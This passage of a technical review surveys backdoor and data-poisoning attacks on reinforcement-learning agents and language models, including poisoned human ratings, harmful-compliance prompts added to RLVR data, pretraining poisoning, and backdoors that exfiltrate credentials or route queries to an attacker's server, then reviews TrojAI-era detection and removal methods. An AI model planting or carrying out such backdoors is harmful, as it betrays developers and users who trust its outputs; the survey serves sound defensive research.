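*CS-GBA* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on cautious algorithms that requires poisoning only 5% of the records instead of 10%. The attacker trains a value network on the clean data and selects the records for which its estimate is furthest from the target $y$, because these should have the most influence on what the victim learns. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also concentrates its changes on records with large errors, which it calls "leverage points".

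The attacker finds a harmful action by starting from the recorded one and changing it in a few small steps that lower its estimated value. The result stays close to actions in the data, so a cautious algorithm is less likely to reject it. The trigger sets one sensor reading to a high but valid value that conflicts with related readings. According to the paper's text, poisoned records get the maximum reward, but its algorithm uses the same 75th percentile as BAFFLE.

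The table gives average returns when the trigger appeared at every tenth step. BAFFLE still had its 10% budget.

| Task and algorithm | No trigger: BAFFLE | No trigger: CS-GBA | Trigger: BAFFLE | Trigger: CS-GBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D, CQL | 3,402 | 3,430 | 1,336 | 452 |
| Walker2D, IQL | 1,227 | 1,429 | 511 | 141 |
| Walker2D, BCQ | 2,052 | 2,035 | 1,081 | 372 |
| Half-Cheetah, CQL | 4,695 | 4,726 | 2,944 | 2,873 |
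| Half-Cheetah, IQL | 4,641 | 4,672 | 3,367 | 2,395 |
| Half-Cheetah, BCQ | 4,591 | 4,607 | 3,569 | 3,288 |
| Hopper, CQL | 951 | 1,941 | 29 | 33 |
| Hopper, IQL | 1,006 | 1,057 | 37 | 35 |
| Hopper, BCQ | 2,157 | 2,174 | 2,043 | 1,139 |

CS-GBA did clearly more harm than BAFFLE in Walker2D. In Hopper with CQL, both attacks did severe damage, but BAFFLE also halved the agent's return when the trigger was absent, which a developer would probably notice.

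CS-GBA's advantage was much smaller when the trigger appeared less often. With the trigger at every 20th step, the CQL agent in Walker2D still earned 3,166 under CS-GBA and 3,234 under BAFFLE. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps in a row, BAFFLE did slightly more harm to the BCQ agent in Hopper. The tables do not show how much results varied between training runs, so small differences are weak evidence that one attack is better.

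Choosing influential records made a large difference in some tests. In Walker2D with CQL and the trigger at every tenth step, the return was 2,972 after poisoning a random 5% of records and 452 after poisoning the selected records. But with 20 triggered steps in a row, the returns were almost the same, at 1,803 and 1,791. Adding more poison could also work against the attacker, since doubling the budget to 10% reduced the return without the trigger from 3,430 to 2,382.

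Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker has the full dataset, which fits a dishonest publisher better than someone who contributes a small part of the data.

### BackdooRL: copying sabotaged games

In BackdooRL, Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor in agents for two-player games, such as a race between simulated humanoids or a sumo match. The attacker is a dishonest developer who supplies the finished agent and later plays against it. The attacker can then trigger the backdoor by standing still for a while, without tampering with what the victim observes.

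The attacker first trains an agent to lose quickly by reversing the usual reward and adding a small penalty for each step. Speed matters because the victim's memory of the trigger fades after the opponent starts moving again. The losing agent lost in 12–51% fewer steps than one that did nothing.

The attacker then writes a simple program that plays to win until the opponent shows the trigger, then hands control to the losing agent. This program would be easy to spot, so the attacker records its games and trains an ordinary network to imitate them. The program keeps track of whether the trigger has appeared, but the recordings leave this out, so the network has to infer it from the opponent's movements.

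| Game | Wins: normal agent | Wins: backdoored agent, no trigger | Wins: backdoored agent, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% |
| Sumo | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% |

The trigger reduced the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points, but that did not always help the opponent. In the humanoid version of Run to Goal, 69.3% of triggered games were ties, and the victim's losses fell from 52.2% to 20.8%, so the paper's claim that losses rose by 4% to 33% holds for only three of the four games. The normal agents never faced an opponent that paused, so the table does not show how much of the change came from the pause itself.

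Fine-tuning on 1,000 normal games raised the triggered win rate by 7 to 15 points in three of the four games but lowered it in the fourth. Further training made almost no difference.

### Why imitation brings back the label

The loss for an imitating network has the same form as an image classifier's, with the recorded action as the label:

$$\sum_{t} \ell\big(\pi(s_t),\, a_t\big)$$

The victim's training does not use the reward, so the attacker does not need to falsify it, and the victim does not have to discover the harmful action by trial and error.

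Some offline reinforcement learning methods work in nearly the same way. A Decision Transformer, for example, learns to predict the recorded action from recent states, recent actions and the return still to come. In *TrojanTO*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that changing the rewards in poisoned records had almost no effect on how well a backdoor worked in such models. The choice of trigger and target action mattered much more.

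Clean-label poisoning works even on agents trained to imitate an expert. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, added a small red patch to some images in which an expert driver was accelerating, and left the recorded actions unchanged. Altering 2.31% of the dataset made the trained agent accelerate in 96% of images with the patch, compared with 31% for an agent trained on clean data. Its normal driving score barely changed. In photographs of animals, correct labels made a simple trigger hard to learn because the network could already predict the label from the animal. The expert's next action is often hard to predict from a single view of the road, so the network may rely more on the patch.

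An agent's mistake affects what it sees next, unlike a classifier's. Kalra and colleagues showed the patch at up to 100 steps per drive. Showing it at random moments reduced the average score only from 833 to 795. When they showed it at moments when the agent was almost certain that it should do something other than accelerate, the average fell to −4,732, although results varied widely.

Longer target behaviours are harder to plant. In *AttackVLA* (2025), the attacker places an object in a robot's view and replaces the whole recorded sequence of actions with another. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that make a robot carry out a different task, such as picking up a cup when told to pick up a bowl. When 1% of the demonstrations were poisoned and the robot models were trained in the ordinary way on the mixed data, they completed the attacker's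 task in 8% to 18% of trials on average, depending on the model and attack. The rate rose to 75–80% when the attacker also optimised the trigger and controlled the fine-tuning.

An attacker can poison a dataset and then leave if the data exist before training, even when the method is reinforcement learning. BAFFLE's attacker does this to offline agents. BackdooRL's attacker also trains the network, but the last stage is ordinary imitation, so a developer who downloaded the sabotaged recordings and trained on them could unknowingly plant the same backdoor. What the attacker has to falsify depends on how the agent learns. If the agent copies actions, the attacker can plant a backdoor by altering observations and actions, or only observations in a clean-label attack. If the agent learns values, the attacker usually has to falsify rewards as well.

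## Language models trained with reinforcement learning

A language model trained with reinforcement learning learns partly from stored data, like an offline agent, and partly from its own experience, like an online one. Its prompts, any human ratings and the text from earlier stages of training exist before reinforcement learning begins, but during reinforcement learning the model generates the answers that earn rewards.

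In the terms used for games, the prompt is the observation, the model is the policy, and the answer is the action. The reward usually comes after the whole answer is finished. An outsider cannot write these answers or change their scores without breaking into the training system, but may be able to poison the stored data in advance, as BAFFLE's attacker does. The attack's success depends on how directly the stored data affect the answers the model learns to give.

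### Human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with people who compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer $x$ to a prompt $p$ a score $r(p, x)$. The loss on one comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(p, x_{\text{chosen}}) - r(p, x_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

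where $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The loss is small when the chosen answer has a much higher score than the rejected one. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO changes the language model's weights so that its answers score higher.

A dishonest rater can swap the chosen and rejected answers whenever a prompt contains the trigger, which has the same effect on the reward model as a changed label has on a classifier. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated such a rater by taking about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had published and altering some of them. They aimed to make Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters comply with any harmful request that contained the trigger.

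The table shows how often the reward model gave the safer of two answers the higher score.

| Share of ratings poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the ratings, or 212 comparisons, was enough to make the reward model favour the harmful answer more often than not, but not to plant a backdoor in a language model trained with it. Rando and Tramèr tested the language models on 224 prompts and scored the answers with a reward model trained on clean ratings. With one pass over the training prompts, the backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the ratings were poisoned. Both model sizes became vulnerable at about the same poisoning rate.

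This tenfold gap exists partly because a poisoning rate of 0.5% only weakly corrupted the reward model. If the trigger exactly reversed its choices, the 7B reward model's accuracy would fall from 73.1% to 26.9%. At 0.5% poisoning, accuracy was 42.5%, so the model still scored the safer answer higher in many cases. At 5% the reversal was almost complete, and Rando and Tramèr found that the differences in score also grew with the poisoning rate.

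The rest of the gap arises because the language model generates the answers it is trained on. As in LavaWorld, the average push towards the target action is roughly $\pi^+A^+$, its probability times its advantage. The rater can raise $A^+$ by corrupting the reward model, but cannot make the language model write a harmful answer for the reward model to score. If the language model nearly always refuses, $\pi^+$ is small. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the trigger also appears in only one prompt in 200. Rando and Tramèr suggest another possible reason: human raters often disagree, so RLHF already has to tolerate many inconsistent ratings.

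Two changes made a poisoning rate of 3% sufficient. One was to poison only prompts about a single topic, murder, but the backdoor then worked poorly on other topics. The other was to train the language model for two passes instead of one. The resulting backdoor was weaker than with one pass at 5%, even though two passes at 3% include more triggered prompts. Rando and Tramèr infer that the rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts used in training. However, the extra pass did not strengthen the reward model, which was still trained on fewer poisoned ratings than at 5%.

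The attack also requires the developer to reuse the raters' prompts when training the language model. If the developer used new prompts, the trigger would never appear during this training, and the language model could not learn how the reward model responds to it.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested attacks that also poison the data for supervised fine-tuning, which comes before RLHF. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 2% of the refusals in the fine-tuning data (90 examples) gave an attack success rate above 90%, but RLHF with clean ratings then reduced it almost to zero. Poisoning 5% of the ratings and none of the fine-tuning data had almost no effect. When they poisoned both, the attack worked on all but the smallest model.

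The exploration problem could explain this result. Poisoned fine-tuning makes the model more likely to give harmful answers to triggered prompts, and the poisoned reward model can then reward those answers. It is less clear why 5% of the ratings was enough for Rando and Tramèr but not for Sanderson and colleagues. Rando and Tramèr's main experiments also included poisoned data in supervised fine-tuning, although they write that the attack works without it.

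Poisoned ratings have a stronger effect when the model does not generate answers during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on stored pairs of answers without a reward model, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. With DPO, Sanderson and colleagues needed to poison only 2% of the ratings to reach a success rate of 100%, without earlier poisoning.

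### Prompts with automatically checked answers

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks each answer, for example by comparing it with a stored reference answer. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It uses no human ratings, so Sanderson and colleagues consider its most common algorithm, GRPO, essentially immune to poisoned preferences. But an attacker might still be able to poison the prompts.

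GRPO generates a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. If answer $i$ receives reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose one of eight answers earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about $-0.4$. A rare success therefore has a large influence. But if all eight answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

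In *Backdoors in RLVR* (April 2026), Guo, Shi and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. They added training prompts for which the model could earn the usual reward by complying with a harmful request but earned nothing by refusing. The checking program worked correctly throughout.

The attack relies on the model complying occasionally before it has learned to do so. If it complies 1% of the time, a group of eight answers has about an 8% chance of containing at least one such answer:

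$$1 - 0.99^8 \approx 0.08$$

Guo and colleagues found that models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes comply if asked enough times. Reinforcement learning then makes them comply more often.

Each training set contained 200 poisoned prompts, added to about 8,000 mathematics problems (2.4% of the data), 13,000 science questions (1.5%) or 10,000 programming tasks (2.0%). In the table, an attack counts as successful if at least one of eight answers to a harmful request is harmful.

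| Model | Trained on clean data | Poisoned: mathematics | Poisoned: science | Poisoned: programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 13–14% | 74.4% | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 15–16% | 67.1% | 61.9% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | about 11% | 64.3% | 60.5% | 62.8% |
| Mistral, 7B | about 26% | 73.2% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 11–12% | 75.7% | 72.9% | 76.3% |

The poisoning barely changed the models' scores on ordinary tasks or on safety tests without the trigger. Changing the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned prompts fixed also made little difference, much as Souly and colleagues found for supervised fine-tuning.

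The abstract reports that the trigger reduces safety performance by an average of 73%, which is hard to reconcile with these results, where the average success rate rises by about 54 percentage points, from 15% to 69%. Even this rise probably overstates the effect of the poisoning, because the trigger is a long set of instructions that makes an unpoisoned model less likely to refuse, and the clean models seem to have been tested without it. In the original 7B Qwen model, adding the trigger raised the average success rate on three sets of harmful requests from 14% to 23%. In the poisoned model, the average with the trigger was 65%.

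Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker can add both prompts and reference answers to the training set, perhaps by publishing a dataset that developers download. The attacker does not need to write the model's answers, change its rewards or know which model the developer will use. But the developer has to accept 200 long, unusual prompts that contain harmful requests, in a dataset that is supposed to consist of mathematics or programming problems. The reward must also depend only on the answer to the problem, because penalising harmful text would weaken the incentive that the attack relies on.

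The same study compared three ways of planting this kind of backdoor. Supervised fine-tuning was the most efficient, with about 50 poisoned examples matching the effect of 200 prompts in RLVR, and RLHF was the least effective. We would expect this order because the attacker has less control in each method. In supervised fine-tuning the attacker writes the answer, in RLVR the attacker chooses which kinds of answer earn a reward, and in RLHF the attacker can only influence a reward model through ratings. However, the RLVR backdoor worked more broadly, succeeding 82% of the time on harmful programming and computer-use tasks unlike those in training, compared with 39% for the fine-tuned backdoor.

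An attacker has more control over GRPO training if the developer splits the work among computers that other people own. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies this arrangement, in which a dishonest participant can supply some of the generated answers directly.

### Poisoned text from pretraining

An attacker may not need to poison any data used in reinforcement learning. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models with up to 7 billion parameters. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The researchers did not test whether the attacks would survive reinforcement learning.

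Hu and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with their models that run an attacker's command. After the poisoned pretraining, they used only clean data for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. The table shows their 4-billion-parameter models at each stage, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned. The rare trigger is a string that does not occur in normal text, placed at a random point in the prompt. The ordinary trigger is any file path that contains a certain company's name.

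| Trigger and measure | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, at least one success in 32 attempts | 1.1% | 16.2% | 16.4% | 12.5% |
| Range over three runs | 0.2–2.6% | 3.9–26.0% | 3.2–26.6% | 1.9–22.4% |
| Rare, average success per attempt | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Ordinary, at least one success in 32 attempts | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Range over three runs | 1.3–85.0% | 83.8–97.7% | 82.5–97.1% | 87.9–96.7% |
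| Ordinary, average success per attempt | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |

Models pretrained on clean data never produced the command at any stage with either trigger. Hu and colleagues trained only one such model of each size, but the 0.0% rate over thousands of prompts leaves little doubt that the poisoning caused the behaviour.

Clean fine-tuning raised the success rate from 1.1% to 16.2% because it taught the model the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. The model could then apply the association between trigger and command that it had already learned. The 1.1% measured after pretraining alone mostly reflects the model's inability to act as an agent.

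The later fall from 16.4% to 12.5% is small compared with the differences between runs, so it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning removes the backdoor. The rare trigger worked much better on some prompts than on others. If every attempt had an independent 2.7% chance of success, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed on about 58% of prompts, rather than the observed 12.5%.

The results also depended on the model and on the design of the poisoned documents. After GRPO, the rare trigger succeeded at least once on 4.8% of prompts in models with 1.7 billion parameters and 1.3% in models with 0.6 billion. With another document design, it succeeded on at most 1% of prompts at every model size and training stage. Runs with only 250 poisoned documents produced no successful attacks.

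Reinforcement learning was also a small part of this training, with 200 command-line tasks compared with more than 130,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. Commercial developers use far more reinforcement learning, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive that much.

Even so, the attack avoids the main obstacle in LavaWorld, where an attacker had nothing to poison before training began. A language model has already been trained on other data when reinforcement learning starts, so an attacker who contributed some of that data may be able to plant a backdoor without access to the prompts, answers or rewards used later.

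### What reinforcement learning does to an existing backdoor

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where a developer downloads a backdoored model and trains it to fix software. The trigger was a comment in a program, and the target behaviour was to send the attacker a file of passwords and other credentials. Before the developer's training, the backdoor worked every time. The developer then trained the models on clean examples, followed by 150 steps of GRPO on clean tasks. The paper also tests a strengthened backdoor, where the attacker trained the model further before release so that later clean training would disrupt the backdoor less.

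| Model | Ordinary backdoor: after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor: after GRPO | Strengthened backdoor: after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor: after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed much of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning had almost no further effect. Each figure comes from one attempt on each of 100 inputs, so differences of one or two points are not meaningful. In another test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the 30B model rose from 6% to 12% during GRPO, an increase that could also be due to chance.

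The 30B results are less worrying than they look, because the attack badly damaged that model. It solved 33.7% of a standard set of software problems before the attacker altered it and 6.7% afterwards, so a developer who tested the download would probably have rejected it. The 7B model had solved none of the problems to begin with, so the same test would not have alerted its developer.

These results seem to conflict with those of Sanderson and colleagues, who found that clean RLHF almost eliminated a backdoor. The results probably differ because clean training weakens a backdoor faster when it opposes the target behaviour, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. RLHF for safety opposes the backdoor by rewarding the model for refusing harmful requests, whereas training on software problems does not oppose it. However, Zhan and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger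 and colleagues, in which backdoors that inserted security flaws into code survived safety training with PPO.

Reinforcement learning can also make a backdoor much stronger if the target behaviour earns a higher reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned the supervised fine-tuning of two models, Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The target behaviour was sending the user's question to a server that the attacker controlled. After fine-tuning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time. The developer then ran GRPO with clean prompts and correct rewards. But the attacker's server returned correct answers, so the models received higher rewards when they used it than when they didn't.

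In a version without a trigger, both models eventually consulted the server for nearly all training prompts. On questions from other datasets, the rate was about 20% for Qwen and 13% for Claude. In a version with a trigger, GRPO raised the rate on triggered questions from other datasets to about 30% for Qwen and 73% for Claude. On questions without the trigger, Qwen never consulted the server and Claude did about 7% of the time.

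The attacker can also use the server to influence the model's answers. When the server added a recommendation for one brand of 3D printer to its replies, Qwen learned to copy the recommendation. By the end of training, Qwen mentioned that brand in 68% of answers to new questions about printers, up from 7%, even when it did not contact the server. Claude refused to copy the recommendation.

Besides poisoned data, this attack needs a developer who lets the model connect to the internet during training and an attacker who keeps the server running and supplies better answers than the model can find by itself. In the experiments, the server held the correct answer to every training and test question. The version with a trigger also needs the trigger to appear often in the developer's own prompts, so Lai and colleagues chose a phrase common in public datasets.

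The initial backdoor must also be strong enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen it further. When Lai and colleagues poisoned a smaller share of the fine-tuning data, 600 steps of GRPO did not strengthen the behaviour. They expect reinforcement learning to leave a behaviour unchanged if it is unrelated to the reward, and to suppress it if it lowers the reward.

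## TrojAI and later work: detecting and removing backdoors

How a defender can look for a backdoor depends on what they have access to. A company that trained its own model can search the training data for poisoned examples, but one that bought or downloaded a model usually has only the finished network and has to look for a backdoor in its weights or behaviour.

### Searching the training data

Tran, Li and Mądry published a method called spectral signatures in 2018. The defender first trains a network on the suspect dataset. For every example with a given label, say "speed limit", the defender records the activations of the last layer before the output as a vector $r_i$. The defender then finds the direction $v$ in which these vectors vary most, and scores each example by its distance from the average $\bar r$ in that direction:

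$$\text{score}_i = \big(v \cdot (r_i - \bar r)\big)^2$$

After doing this for every label, the defender deletes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the network on the rest.

The method works when the trigger moves enough examples far enough from the others. Suppose the clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction, and a share $\varepsilon$ of all examples carry the trigger and lie a distance $d$ from the clean ones. The triggered examples add $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$ to the variance in the trigger's direction. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and $d = 10$, the added variance is 4.75, so the trigger's direction stands out. With $\varepsilon = 0.025\%$ and the same $d$, it is only 0.025, and ordinary differences between clean images would hide the trigger's direction.

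Activation clustering compresses the same activations to a few dimensions and sorts the examples with each label into two groups. If someone has relabelled stop signs that have a sticker on them as speed limits, the real speed-limit signs should fall into one group and the stop signs into the other, because the network uses different features to give them the same label.

Both methods examine the data one label at a time, and both need a stored dataset that the defender can delete examples from. The buyer of a model rarely has that dataset. Reese and colleagues write that this is why the TrojAI programme concentrated on inspecting finished models.

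### Inspecting the weights

In the three-pixel classifier described earlier, the large weight on the unused pixel might have revealed the backdoor. Weight analysis involves checking the weights of real networks for similar oddities, without running the networks on any input.

One TrojAI team computed simple statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average weight and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The team then trained an ordinary classifier on these statistics from networks known to be clean or backdoored. The statistics should not depend on the order of the neurons, because an attacker can reorder the neurons without changing what the network computes.

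Another team's method can work without example networks. If a trigger works on every input, the final layer has to assign the target class to a much wider range of features than any other class. The weights leading to that class therefore tend to have an unusually large sum. Suppose the sums for five classes are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 4.3. Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier, divides the gap next to the suspicious value by the full range:

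$$Q = \frac{4.3 - 2.3}{4.3 - 2.0} \approx 0.87$$

A value this close to 1 suggests that the fifth class is a backdoor's target. How much these sums naturally vary depends on the network design, so the team could set a better threshold when it had many clean and backdoored networks to compare.

Weight analysis became less accurate as models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network can spread a backdoor over many small weight changes, whereas a network that needs most of its capacity for the main task has less spare capacity to encode one. Detection is much easier if the suspect model is a fine-tuned copy of a public one, because the defender can subtract the original weights and examine only the changes.

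### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that forces one output. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), the best-known version for images, Wang, Yao and colleagues look for a mask $m$, which determines how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern $\Delta$ to put there. For a candidate target $t$, the defender solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \operatorname{avg}\; \ell\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\; t\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

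where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term is low when the pattern makes the network answer $t$ for many different clean images $x$. The second term penalises large masks, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The defender starts from a random mask and pattern and improves them in small steps, in the same way that training improves weights, but the network's own weights stay fixed.

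The defender repeats the search for every label and compares the sizes of the masks. A pattern might have to cover much of a sign to make a clean network read any sign as a speed limit, but a sticker-sized pattern is enough if the network has a backdoor for that label. A label whose mask is much smaller than the rest therefore suggests a backdoor.

The search is slow, especially if the trigger affects only one class, because the defender may have to try every pair of source and target classes. For one object-detection round, TrojAI allowed ten minutes per model, but several existing scanners took an average of 50 hours. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut the time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early.

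Text causes another difficulty, because the search adjusts its pattern gradually and there is nothing halfway between two words. The same team solved this by searching over weighted mixtures of all the tokens in the vocabulary. Each mixture is spread over many tokens at first, so the search can move smoothly, and the software then gradually forces the mixture towards a single token.

Searching for a small mask is also the wrong approach if the trigger is large. Some TrojAI triggers were colour filters over the whole image, like those in photo apps. Others worked only in one colour, in one part of the image or on one class of object.

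### How TrojAI tested detectors

During the programme, TrojAI's test teams trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. For each round, they released some models, labelled by whether they had a backdoor, and kept others secret. Researchers submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST tested on the secret models using machines with no network connection. Each detector had to estimate the probability that a model contained a backdoor.

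The main score eventually became the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector assigns a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher probability of being backdoored than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows results from selected rounds. The weight-analysis figures come from one team, and the other column shows the best figure Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion.

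| Round | Secret test models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | – | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | – | 0.93 |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | 504 | – | 0.95 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| LavaWorld agents, July 2023 | 238 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Randomized LavaWorld agents, August 2023 | 296 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
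| Android malware, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | – | 1.00 |

A detector can have a good AUC but unreliable probabilities. TrojAI therefore also scored detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes; lower scores are better. A detector that always output 50% would score about 0.69. In the network-traffic round, the weight-analysis detector ranked models better than chance but scored 0.97, which is worse than always outputting 50%.

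The tests also favoured the detectors in some ways, because many detectors learned from labelled models much like the secret test models. The first round provided 1,000 labelled models, although later rounds deliberately provided far fewer. One team found that its accuracy rose by about 10% each time the number of training models increased tenfold. Someone who downloads a single model from the internet is unlikely to have such a collection.

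Backdoors were also far more common in the tests than they probably are elsewhere. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half of all models have backdoors, 90% of the flagged models have one. If only one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the detector flags more than 100 clean models for each backdoored one it catches.

### Natural trojans and poor transfer

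Some false alarms come from what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. A network may learn a shortcut from unpoisoned data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit the shortcut much like a planted trigger. Trigger inversion can therefore find a small, effective pattern in a network that nobody has tampered with, so finding one reveals a real weakness but is not evidence of sabotage.

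TrojAI's Purdue team tried to tell planted triggers from natural ones by comparing features inside the network. If a pattern changes only features that normally distinguish the two classes, as antlers might distinguish a deer from a horse, it is probably natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%.

Natural trojans were common in a round whose models were not trained to resist adversarial examples. The test teams later tried to make their models as accurate and robust as they reasonably could, so that detectors would find backdoors instead of ordinary errors. Models from public repositories may not have had such careful training, so they may cause more false alarms.

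Detectors also transferred poorly between domains. According to Reese and colleagues, a technique that worked on images often failed on text. The general approach could stay the same, but the teams had to do substantial work to adapt it.

### Scanning language models

Reese and colleagues are especially pessimistic about detecting backdoors in large language models. They consider traditional detection computationally infeasible for these models because an attacker can choose from an enormous number of possible phrases, and the trigger need not be a phrase. They describe an attack that edits a model's weights so that a whole topic, such as computer science, acts as the trigger.

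In TrojAI's April 2024 round, two teams ranked all the backdoored models above all the clean ones. The Purdue team's method, BAIT, searches for the target output instead of the trigger. A poisoned model was trained on the same target text many times, so it is likely to complete that text when given only the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary to the end of a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same text for every prompt. On 125 models, mostly the team's own, its average AUC was 0.98. Older methods that the team adapted for comparison averaged 0.61.

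The secret test set in the TrojAI round had only 12 models. If half of them had backdoors, a random ranking would separate the two groups perfectly once in 924 tries, so the result was probably not luck. But 12 models are too few to show how often the method would fail. The test teams acknowledge that the backdoors were also easy to find, because the trigger and the target were fixed strings. Given the first token of a trigger, a model would often generate the rest.

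A later TrojAI dataset used a less rigid target. When the trigger appeared, the model answered the question correctly and then advertised a made-up product related to the question. The models wrote advertisements that were not in their training data, so a scanner that looks for one repeated text has much less to find in them.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues also use memorisation. They prompt a model to reveal poisoned examples it memorised in training, then reconstruct a working trigger from the fragments, guided by unusual patterns in the model's outputs and attention. The method needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or target, and it recovered triggers from a range of models. So the pessimism seems too strong for backdoors built from fixed phrases, at least when the defender has the weights. It is more justified when the trigger is a topic or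 the target is a general change in behaviour.

### Removing a backdoor

A company may want to repair an expensive model instead of discarding it. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, then briefly retrains the network. It targets neurons that detect the trigger, like those Gu and colleagues found in *BadNets*. Selective amnesia trains the network on clean images with random labels until it loses both its main task and the backdoor, then restores the main task with a small set of correctly labelled images.

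TrojAI scored repairs by "fidelity", which rewards a lower attack success rate (ASR) and penalises lost accuracy:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

For a clean model the first factor is set to 1, so only lost accuracy counts.

On image classifiers, the best method that Reese and colleagues describe reduced the attack success rate to 7% and kept accuracy on clean images at 96–98%. They give its fidelity as 0.97 in a table and 0.94 in the text, compared with 0.52 for simple weight pruning. The method leaves the weights unchanged. For each input, it compares the network's activations with those from 300 reference images and corrects them if they look suspicious. It learned to do this from 288 traffic-sign networks, half of them backdoored,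 which is another resource an ordinary developer would lack.

Repairing language models was much harder. On a leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, but its repaired models still gave the target output on 66% of triggered inputs. The leaderboard's averages imply that 12 of the 21 secret models had backdoors and 9 were clean, so a program that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. Another entry reduced the attack success rate to 41%, but its models' average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell to 25%, no better than random guessing.

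Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is unsolved. Existing methods can weaken a backdoor, but a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

### Classifier defences applied to agents

In the TrojDRL paper, Kiourti and colleagues also tested whether defences designed for classifiers would work on their Atari agents. Spectral signatures were unsuitable because the method ends with retraining. A defender who deletes the suspicious steps has no correct actions to use for supervised retraining, and collecting new experience from the game could expose the agent to the attacker again.

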